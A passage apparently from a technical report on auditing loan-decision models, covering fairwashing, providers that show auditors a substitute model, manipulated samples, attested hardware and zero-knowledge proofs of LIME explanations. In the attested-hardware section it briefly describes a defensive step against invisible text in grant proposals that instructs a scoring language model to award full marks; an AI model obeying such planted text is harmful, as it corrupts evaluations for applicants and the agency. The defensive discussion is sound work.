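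The survey is also inconsistent about a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues. It first says the paper proves that no explanation method of a certain type can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but later calls it a set of specific constructions rather than a universal theorem. It also says that Carranza and colleagues showed in 2023 that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions. If so, probably no fast method works in every case, but a detector could still catch many ordinary cases.

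Popoola and Sheppard also offer an impossibility proof, arguing that a method which sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't always tell fair explanations from unfair ones. Their argument relies on a provider that uses one model to answer the auditor's queries and another to assess real applicants. Incoherent pairs among real applicants avoid this problem, because both decisions come from the lender's actual business.

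## Checking that auditors see the same system as users

The auditor is one of the four roles, and the lender knows when it is dealing with an auditor. It legitimately writes different texts for auditors and applicants, but it can also give auditors different decisions from those applicants receive. Volkswagen did the equivalent when it built cars that detected an emissions test and lowered their emissions only during the test.

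A lender whose model treats two areas differently can hide this from an auditor in two ways. It can connect the auditor's queries to a substitute model that treats every postcode alike, while the real model goes on assessing applicants. Or, if the auditor asks for past decisions instead of access to a model, it can make the two areas look similar by choosing which decisions to hand over, without falsifying any records.

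*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases at Meta in which outsiders found that what they had studied didn't match the real service. In one, the data Meta had given to scientists was inconsistent. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects. Neither case proves that Meta intended to mislead anyone. The researchers add that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a dishonest provider time to prepare.

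Explanation methods have the same weakness. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a provider could make LIME and SHAP present a biased model as a fair one. Later defences include a fairwashing detector by Shamsabadi and colleagues. Others compare the provider's answers with something the provider doesn't control, without relying on explanations.

### Comparing the audit interface with real decisions

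The simplest of these checks compares the results from the audit interface, which the lender runs, with decisions that real applicants received. The auditor collects those decisions from the applicants without the lender's help, submits the same applications to the interface, and counts the disagreements. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed such two-source audits in 2023.

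One source isn't enough, as the lender from the previous section illustrates. It approves 300 of 500 southern applicants and 200 of 500 northern ones. Suppose the auditor applies the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. The real ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the lender should fail. But it would pass if the interface turned 40 of the 300 northern refusals into approvals, for a total of 240. The interface's answers wouldn't look wrong, because a fair lender could have given the same ones.

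The lender may need to lie even less than that. An auditor with few queries can measure the ratio only roughly, and has to give the lender the benefit of the doubt. The smallest share of northern refusals that the interface has to reverse is

γ = ((r − ε) × S − N) / (1 − N)

Here r is the required ratio (0.8), S and N are the real approval rates in the south and north, and ε is the auditor's margin for sampling error. The margin shrinks as the number of queries grows. With no margin, γ = (0.48 − 0.40)/0.60 = 13.3%, which corresponds to the 40 refusals above.

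If the auditor also has real decisions to compare, they can take northerners whom the lender refused and submit their applications to the interface. Each refusal that the interface reverses can show that it differs from the system used on real applicants. The number of applications needed for 99% confidence follows from the earlier formula for incoherent pairs, with γ in place of p.

| Queries used to measure the ratio | Margin ε | Refusals the lender must reverse | Matched refusals needed to catch it |
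|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 40 of 300 (13.3%) | 33 |
| About 2,400 | 0.05 | 25 of 300 (8.3%) | 53 |
| About 600 | 0.10 | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 136 |

If an audit measures fairness only roughly, a lender can lie less often and still appear fair, which makes the lying harder to detect. Even if 100 matched refusals show no disagreement, the interface could still be reversing up to 4.5% of refusals.

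The number of comparisons needed also depends on whose applications the auditor matches. The lender has no reason to change its answers about southerners or approved northerners. If the auditor matched applicants at random from both areas, only 4% of comparisons would expose one of the 40 reversals, and the auditor would need 113 comparisons instead of 33. But an auditor who didn't yet suspect the lender of using postcodes wouldn't know to concentrate on the north.

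A lender might search its database for each application the auditor submits and give the true decision whenever it finds a match. The auditor can counter this by measuring the approval ratio on the same applications. If the lender answers truthfully, the ratio is about 0.67, and if it doesn't, its answers disagree with the applicants' letters.

### When the independent source has errors

So far, a single disagreement has been enough to conclude that the auditor was deceived. That only works if the applicants' data is perfect, and it won't be. People misremember their income, and overruled scores and model updates can cause innocent differences, as they can in incoherent pairs. In other audits, the second source may lack the protected attribute, so the auditor has to guess, for example, an applicant's sex from a first name.

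Suppose such errors make 5% of comparisons come out wrong. An honest lender would then produce about five disagreements in 100. A lender that reverses 13.3% of refusals would produce more, but not simply 18.3%, because an error sometimes cancels a reversal. The expected share is

0.133 × 0.95 + 0.867 × 0.05 = 17%

If the auditor accuses the lender only when there are ten or more disagreements in 100, an honest lender has a 2.8% chance of being accused and the dishonest one a 98% chance.

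With an error rate of 20%, the auditor should expect 20 disagreements for an honest lender and 28 for a dishonest one, and the likely ranges around those numbers overlap a good deal. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor has to see at least 28 disagreements before accusing a lender, and would then catch a dishonest one only slightly more than half the time. More comparisons would help, unless the error rate were 50%, because honest and dishonest lenders would then both disagree with the second source half the time.

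The auditor must estimate the error rate without the lender's help. If the lender could persuade the auditor that applicants' records are wrong 17% of the time, its 17 disagreements would look normal. The auditor can estimate the rate more safely by checking a sample of applicants' figures against their payslips and bank statements.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether an auditor that can't collect any real decisions can instead rely on cases for which it already knows the right answer. For a loan model, these might be past borrowers who are known to have repaid or defaulted. The auditor checks whether the model's answers are plausible as well as fair. A competent lender probably wouldn't use a model that gets too many of the known cases wrong.

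The auditor has to choose how many errors to tolerate. The theory assumes that the tolerance is wide enough to include the provider's real model, so an honest provider never fails. It also assumes that at least one fair set of answers falls within the tolerance.

The second assumption is also why the auditor's cases must be secret. A provider that knows the cases, their correct answers and the tolerance can always pass by searching for a set of answers that is both fair and plausible, since at least one exists. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that auditors must not rely on public datasets. They also point out that the detector of Shamsabadi and colleagues, described earlier, has the same weakness because it works from answers that the provider supplies.

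If the cases stay secret, the provider's best option is to start from its real answers and change as few as possible until they are fair. The auditor's chance of detecting this depends on the number of cases n, the tolerance τ, and the distance δ between the correct answers and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. If δ = 0, the correct answers are already fair, and the auditor has no chance of detecting the changes because making the answers fairer doesn't make them less plausible. If δ = τ, detection is certain.

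Between these extremes, the published formula can't be right as it stands. With two cases and δ/τ = 0.7, it gives a detection probability of 145%. The geometry behind it requires a plus sign where the paper has a minus:

P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. With the plus sign, the probability in that example is 18%. The paper's lower bound on detection depends on the same minus sign, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it either. The general conclusion still holds. If δ/τ is 0.2, the corrected formula gives a 6% chance of detection with ten cases, 75% with 100, and near certainty with 1,000.

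These numbers assume that every set of answers within the tolerance is equally likely to be the provider's real one. The researchers assume this because the auditor has no information that makes one set more likely than another. Almost all such sets lie so close to the limit that a few more errors would exceed it, but a real model may be well within it.

Suppose the auditor has 200 secret cases, half from each area, and tolerates 20 errors. The lender's real model makes 16. To reach the four-fifths ratio, the interface changes eight northern refusals to approvals. If all eight people had defaulted, the errors rise to 24 and the auditor catches the lender. But if five of the eight had repaid, the real model was wrong to refuse them, and the total falls to 16 − 5 + 3 = 14, making the false answers more accurate than the real ones. This check is therefore worst at detecting discrimination against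 people who would have repaid the loan.

The experiments were less encouraging than the theory. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census data for Minnesota and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. They then measured how much a provider could hide of the gap between white people and everyone else in the census data, and between men and women in the photographs. With no limit on errors, a provider could hide 10 to 20 percentage points, which was nearly always the whole gap.

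They then set the tolerance at the lowest error rate that any of their own models achieved, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases. For smiles, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. It didn't for the other photographic feature or for either employment model, even with 5,000 cases. The researchers explain that smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a low tolerance. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a loan auditor should probably expect results closer to those for employment.

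A loan auditor will also have few cases involving the people it most needs to ask about, the applicants whom lenders usually refuse, because it can only know whether people repaid if somebody lent to them.

### Samples that the provider selects

An auditor who asks for records has to check that they represent all the lender's decisions. Lafargue and colleagues consider an arrangement in which the provider submits part of its data, an auditor calculates the approval ratio, and a supervisory authority with access to the full data tests whether the submitted part resembles it.

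A larger sample makes this kind of selection easier to detect. Suppose the lender hands over 100 southern and 100 northern decisions, and selects the northern ones so that 48 are approvals. That meets the four-fifths rule if the southern sample has the usual 60 approvals. The true northern approval rate is 40%, but a random sample of 100 would contain 48 or more approvals about 6% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% significance level wouldn't reject the lender's sample. With 1,000 decisions from each area and 480 northern approvals, a northern approval rate that high would occur by chance less than once in a million samples.

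Lafargue and colleagues tried several ways of manipulating samples from seven datasets, and then tested the samples for signs of it. Their seven tests used four measures of difference:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each combination of values occurs.
- Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of many functions of the data.
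- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the decisions.

They applied each of the first three twice, once to the complete records and once to only the protected attribute and the decision.

The Wasserstein tests were among the best at detecting manipulation. The Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample from certain methods on three datasets, because those methods produced records that weren't in the original data. They were less useful against methods that only reused existing records. Leaving out the MMD tests hardly changed the results, except on one dataset, where slightly more manipulation went undetected.

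The table shows the highest approval ratio that a manipulated sample reached without any test detecting the manipulation. The samples contained 500 or 1,000 records for the first dataset and 2,000 or 4,000 for the others.

| What the model predicts | Real ratio | Undetected, 10% sample | Undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
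| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven cases, the provider couldn't reach 0.8 undetected, even with the smaller sample. So the paper's conclusion that a provider can "very likely" raise the ratio undetected is true of small improvements, but not of passing the audit. The newer income data and the travel data were easy to disguise because their real ratios were already close to the limit. The fraud data was easy to disguise because the model gives a positive result for only about 1% of accounts, so changing a few records changes the ratio a lot and leaves the rest of the data alone.

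Doubling the sample lowered the undetected ratio everywhere, and the researchers call a larger sample one of the most important protections. They also advise authorities to combine several tests.

The provider in the study could draw up to 100 samples from the manipulated data, run the tests itself, and submit one that passed. When a passing sample existed, the provider typically found it within about four attempts. A regulator could remove this advantage by having an auditor draw the sample, so that the provider could not try again with another.

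### From decisions to explanations

All these results are about decisions and the gap in approval rates between groups. None of the researchers tested whether auditors and users receive the same explanations.

Comparing two sources is the method that transfers best to this setting. An auditor can request an explanation through the audit interface and compare it with the letter that the applicant received. As in a replay, the score and the four contributions should match but the wording may not, so the auditor should compare the claims. Repeated requests through the ordinary channel give the honest error rate, which is how often explanations differ even when auditors and users see the same system. If the main reason changes in 5% of the repeats, five mismatches in 100 comparisons are not suspicious.

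A match doesn't mean the explanation is true, because the lender can send the auditor the same false letters about debt that it sends to applicants. If the lender connected the interface to its real model, its decisions would also match. The auditor would then know it was looking at the right system and could search for incoherent pairs.

Prior knowledge is harder to use, because an auditor may know whether someone repaid a loan but seldom knows why a model refused them. The auditor could still prepare a few secret cases where the reason for refusal is obvious, although most refusals are less clear-cut. For example, if an applicant was average except for enormous debts and her refusal letter cited her income, that would need explaining.

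Selected samples are probably more dangerous for explanations than for decisions. Suppose 2% of the lender's letters reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Leaving them out of a sample would hardly change any overall statistic, as in the fraud data, but the auditor would conclude that the letters contain no such errors.

### A procedure for the auditor

For the loan refusal, an auditor could proceed as follows.

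1. Collect evidence before announcing the audit. Applicants who agree to help can supply their application, the decision, the letter and the receipt. A consumer organisation could keep such a collection permanently, so that it exists before the lender knows of any investigation.
2. Submit unannounced applications through the ordinary channel, from different people and over several weeks. The auditor needs legal authority for this if the applicants are invented, and should keep the profiles realistic. Volunteers with real finances are less likely to stand out, but each application may leave a mark on their credit files.
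3. Put the same applications to the audit interface, one at a time and mixed with others. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a provider finds manipulation easier when it sees every query before it has to answer any of them.
4. Compare the decisions, the contributions and the claims in the letters. For each disagreement, check the model version and the time before drawing any conclusion.
5. Check users' receipts against the log that the lender shows the auditor. If the log has a different letter for 1% of applicants, 459 randomly chosen receipts give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Volunteers aren't a random selection, so the auditor should also approach applicants it has picked itself.
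6. Draw the sample of records. The lender first publishes the head of its log, which fixes the contents, and only then does the auditor choose entry numbers at random. The lender must supply every chosen entry with an inclusion proof, and a missing entry counts against it. For entries it has lawfully deleted, it has to point to the deletion rule.
7. Repeat the check on dates that the lender can't predict, because it can change its model the day after an audit ends.

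## Obtaining proof of how an explanation was computed

If every letter came with proof of how the lender had computed the explanation, the auditor wouldn't have to repeat these checks or infer from samples which model was used for the letter. The lender can provide this proof in three ways. It can give the auditor the model to rerun, run the model on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, or attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

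| | Rerunning the model | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Weights, inputs and explanation settings, all open to the auditor | The same items, sealed inside a processor | Weights hidden behind a commitment, and inputs that the verifier can see |
| What the verifier checks | Whether the recomputed score and attributions match the record | The processor's signature and the hashes of what it loaded | A short proof against the published commitment |
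| Main cost | Slow manual work, and exposure of the model and customer data | Special hardware and some loss of speed | Minutes of computing per explanation, even for a tiny model |
| Whom the verifier still trusts | The lender, to hand over the model it really uses | The chip maker, and whoever approves the software | Whoever set up the proof system and wrote its code |

### Rerunning the model

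US bank examiners already have this kind of access. According to *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), banks send them validation reports and test results, and often the model weights and data too. Preparing and reviewing this material takes about three months, and a model can go wrong much sooner. Every examiner who sees the weights could leak them, and the data contains real customers' records.

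An auditor learns more from a rerun than from the other two methods. With the weights, the auditor can reset any feature, search for incoherent pairs without a query limit, and try a second attribution method. Random sampling needn't be a problem, since *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, with certified bounds.

But the auditor learns only about the model it received. If the lender published a commitment to the model's weights in February, the auditor can confirm that the file matches the commitment, but not that the lender used that model in March. To check that, the auditor has to rerun decisions that real applicants received. Rerunning our applicant's refusal alone isn't enough, because the lender's substitute model also refuses her. She can't do any of this herself, so she has to trust the auditor as well.

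### Attested hardware

Some processors can seal off part of their memory, called a trusted execution environment, so that neither the operating system nor the company running the computer can read or change what is inside. When this environment starts, the processor hashes the software and data loaded into it and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared.

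1. Ordinary software hashes the applicant's file, removes invisible text and hashes the cleaned version. Invisible text might instruct the model to award full marks, so the software logs anything suspicious.
2. The processor measures, meaning hashes, the running software, the model weights, the rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. It signs this measurement together with the time and a fresh random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
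3. The model scores the proposal inside the sealed region.
4. The sealed region signs a bundle containing the output, the measurement, a trusted timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output.
5. The bundle goes into a tamper-evident log.

An outsider with the bundle can make five checks:

1. The processor's signature leads back to the manufacturer.
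2. The measurement matches a public list of the approved model, rubric and prompt, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy.
3. The output matches its hash, so nobody has changed it since.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file that the applicant submitted.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

For the loan refusal, the processor would measure loan-score 3.1, the attribution software with its January reference values, the letter-writing model and letter prompt 12. One signature could then cover the score, the contributions and the wording of the letter.

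An attestation that covers only the letter-writing model's weights isn't enough, because a provider can change a model's output while it runs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests that an attestation should also cover the sampling settings, the serving code, the time, and any rules that filter or steer the text. Otherwise the lender could keep the same weights and add a rule that makes the word "postcode" less likely to appear.

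Bicakci's design is a proposal with no implementation or measurements, but its components exist. Microsoft, for example, offers language models on attested hardware with a public policy listing the approved versions. Bicakci expects some loss of speed and advises agencies to measure it rather than assume it is small.

The five checks also wouldn't stop an agency from scoring the same proposal ten times and keeping the result it liked, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. A language model's scores can vary between runs, and all ten bundles would pass. To prevent this, the sealed software would have to number its runs, and the auditor would have to ask for any that were missing.

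Attested hardware has failed before. Uddin and colleagues mention two attacks on Intel's SGX, an early version of the technology. Foreshadow let attackers read protected memory, and Plundervolt caused errors in protected calculations by lowering the processor's voltage. Bicakci adds that memory timing and power use can leak secrets, and that a state with detailed knowledge of a chip might be able to forge its reports. Most of the paper's precautions concern a cloud company or a rogue employee. A dishonest lender that owns the computer has more time and better access, so the auditor should prefer hardware that someone other than the lender runs.

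The list of approved versions is a simpler weak point. If the lender maintains it, the lender can approve the substitute model, and the second check will pass. Bicakci recommends having an independent body maintain the list.

### ExpProof, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people with incomes below $30,000. An applicant can prove that her income is under the limit without revealing what it is. Similarly, a lender can prove that its model's weights produce a certain score without revealing the weights.

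Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extended this from a model's output to its explanation, apparently for the first time. They chose LIME. In the loan setting, their protocol would run like this:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public. The explanation settings are either public or also under a commitment.
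2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own. The lender adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key of a hash function, which generates the random variations that LIME needs.
3. The lender runs the model on her data and on 300 variations, fits LIME's linear model, and sends her the decision and the five largest coefficients.
4. It also sends a proof that the variations came from the hash function, that the committed model made the decision and classified every variation, and that the linear model fits those results.
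5. Her software checks the proof against the commitments, her data and her random number. It never sees the weights.

The second step stops the lender from trying seeds until it likes the explanation. The lender fixed its number before it knew hers, so it can't choose the sum.

Yadav and colleagues adapted LIME because proof systems work with whole numbers and handle functions such as exponentials badly. They replaced those functions with look-up tables. Fitting the linear model was harder, because it requires a search for the coefficients that minimize the sum of the error and a complexity penalty. Proving every step of the search would be slow, so the lender proves only that the result is good enough.

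It can do so because this kind of problem (called LASSO) has a companion problem, the dual, whose value is never above the lowest achievable total. Suppose the lender's coefficients give a total of 0.4207 and it also presents a dual value of 0.4201. The lowest achievable total can't be below 0.4201, so the lender's total is at most 0.0006 above it. ExpProof accepted a gap of up to 0.001 in the experiments.

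A looser limit would benefit the lender, which could then choose from more sets of coefficients that pass. Yadav and colleagues therefore want the limit to be public, and ideally set by the customer or a regulator. Their bound on the error in the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the limit, so a limit 100 times stricter makes the bound only 10 times tighter.

They also tested simpler versions of LIME, which draw the variations from a uniform distribution instead of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) one, or give near and distant variations equal weight. Another version, BorderLIME, is for applicants far from the threshold, such as ours, whose score is −0.80. If the model also refuses all 300 variations, LIME has no difference to explain. BorderLIME moves away from her in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the decision at the nearest point where it changed.

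### What the proofs cost and how good the explanations are

The experiments used small models: neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests with five or six trees. The researchers trained them on three datasets about income, credit card default and German credit, with 14 to 23 features each. Converting the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

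The table gives the results for Gaussian variations with equal weights, on a server with 64 CPUs.

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

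Even the slowest version of ordinary LIME took about 1.5 minutes for a neural network. If the invented lender used a network this small, it could prove the explanations for its 4,800 decisions in March in 94 hours on one such server, or in 16 days with BorderLIME.

Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of 1,000 points near the applicant for which the explanation predicts the model's decision. They present the results in charts, without exact figures. For ordinary LIME, the simpler versions did about as well as the original, with widely overlapping error bars. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME, and sometimes more so. Its uniform version needed three times as many variations to match the Gaussian one on two of the datasets.

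Fidelity rose in every case when the researchers used 5,000 variations instead of 300. But the times in the table are for 300, and each extra variation requires proof of another run of the model, so the best explanations in the paper would take longer to prove than those times. The fidelity measure also overrates explanations for applicants far from the threshold, because if the model refuses everyone near the applicant, an explanation that always predicts refusal scores 100%.

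Proofs take longer for larger models because the model's runs take longer to prove. This step took 42 seconds for a network with two layers and 319 seconds for one with 40. For both networks, proving the sampling took about 25 seconds and proving the linear fit took about 60. The three parts add up to about 125 seconds for the two-layer network, more than the 1.5 minutes reported for a whole proof, perhaps because proving the parts separately repeats some of the work.

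A model's type can be a bigger obstacle than its size. Uddin and colleagues used ezkl, the same proof software as ExpProof, and found that it couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees without custom work. XGBoost, which predicted real mortgage decisions well in the study by Cheng and colleagues, builds models of this type.

The verifier also has to trust the setup. ExpProof relies on public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so the lender shouldn't generate the parameters. Uddin and colleagues took theirs from a public ceremony in which many people each contribute part of the secret, and a forger would need every part.

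### Larger models and text

ExpProof seems to have no direct successor yet. The proofs published in 2026 concern a model's decisions, text or training. Uddin and colleagues proved the size of the gap in approval rates between groups on 32,768 real US mortgage applications. They split the applications into 32 batches and proved each in less than four seconds, and the result was within 0.0029 of the true gap. With such a proof, a regulator could learn whether a lender treats groups differently without having the model.

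Proofs take much longer for language models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on an input of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is about proving how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens. That figure isn't comparable with the GPT-2 times because it counts only the operations that the proof covers.

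Other designs save time by accepting a weaker guarantee. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider proves the computation for only a sample of the model's layers. The researchers tested it once on a 70-billion-parameter model, using setup parameters they had generated themselves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) leaves a small probability that a provider can pass off another model's output as its own.

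LIME multiplies the proving time because it needs so many runs of the model. Yadav and colleagues cite 15 minutes as the best time in 2024 for proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, an explanation with 300 variations would need 301 proofs, which would take just over three days. For now, a lender that uses a language model to make decisions would do better with attested hardware.

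### The loan refusal with a proof

Suppose the lender published a commitment to its real model in February, and that model uses postcode. In March the lender takes the figures in its evidence record from the substitute model. Requiring a proof would expose this, because the decision and the explanation must both come from the committed weights, so attributions from another model would fail verification. The lender would also have to disclose that it uses postcode, because the applicant's software needs every input to check the proof. The lender therefore couldn't present a model that uses five features as one that uses four.

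A more careful dishonest lender would commit to the substitute. The applicant's proof would then pass, because she is refused under the substitute too. But the second applicant, with the same figures and a southern postcode, was approved, and the substitute can't produce that result, so the lender couldn't prove that decision. Someone who has just received a loan is unlikely to ask for proof, so the lender should have to log a proof for every decision, including approvals. If it claims that officers overruled the score in the unproven cases, the auditor can count how many of those applicants live in the south.

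The proof doesn't show that the inputs are correct. If the lender's software filled in a default account age that was wrong for the applicant, the proof would still be valid. Uddin and colleagues had a similar problem with their mortgage data. The software read a placeholder code as a real number, which distorted the fairness figure they wanted to prove. Our applicant can see the inputs, so she could at least notice a wrong account age.

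The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, not that LIME describes the model well. LIME's linear model can fit badly and the proof will still be valid. A lender could even train its model so that biased decisions come with innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers such a proof for XGBoost.

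The proof also doesn't cover the explanation's wording. ExpProof covers the decision and five coefficients, so an applicant could receive a letter stating that her income counted against her, along with a valid proof that it counted in her favour. Attested hardware can cover the letter as well, but it would show only which model wrote the text. Running a language model on that hardware doesn't make it less likely to reverse the sign of a coefficient.

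The invented lender has an option that needs less computation than proving LIME. The most useful claim in the letter is that a debt ratio at the reference level would have led to approval. To prove it, the lender needs two runs of the model, one with her real figures, which gives −0.80, and one with the debt ratio reset, which gives +0.10. Because the model is additive, three more runs, each resetting one of the other features, would prove all four contributions. This takes five runs instead of 301 and uses no random variations or linear approximation.

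### The provider's choice of method

A lender can follow every rule, say nothing false, and still give an applicant the explanation that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues make this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, which ExpProof quotes in its opening line. Only a true explanation helps someone contest a decision or do better next time, but a complicated model has no single true explanation, so mathematics can't determine which attribution method is right.

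To illustrate this, the researchers used four methods to explain one prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the largest share to the ninth. The provider can also choose the method's settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. A recipient who gets explanations from the same provider over a long period might notice that they keep failing, but most loan applicants get only one letter.

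Fixing the method in advance stops the lender from choosing the method, settings and reference data separately for each applicant. A lender that had committed to its January reference values, for example, couldn't later switch to a more convenient set. But before committing, the lender could still explain last year's refusals with six methods and pick the one whose explanations mentioned embarrassing features least often. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the method, although the prescribed method would be only one of several defensible ones.

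The lender still controls the decision boundary because it trains the model. Several models may predict repayment about equally well, and the lender can use the one whose explanations look best. A proof of training would force the lender to follow the stated procedure on the committed data, but it could still train a hundred models that way and choose which one to publish.

Bordt and colleagues prefer that auditors test decisions directly, since an explanation often adds nothing to such a test. They conclude that removing all of the provider's discretion would require forbidding black-box models for these decisions and using models that people can interpret directly. The invented loan model comes close to being such a model. Once its reference values are fixed, each feature has exactly one contribution, so the lender cannot choose which number to report.
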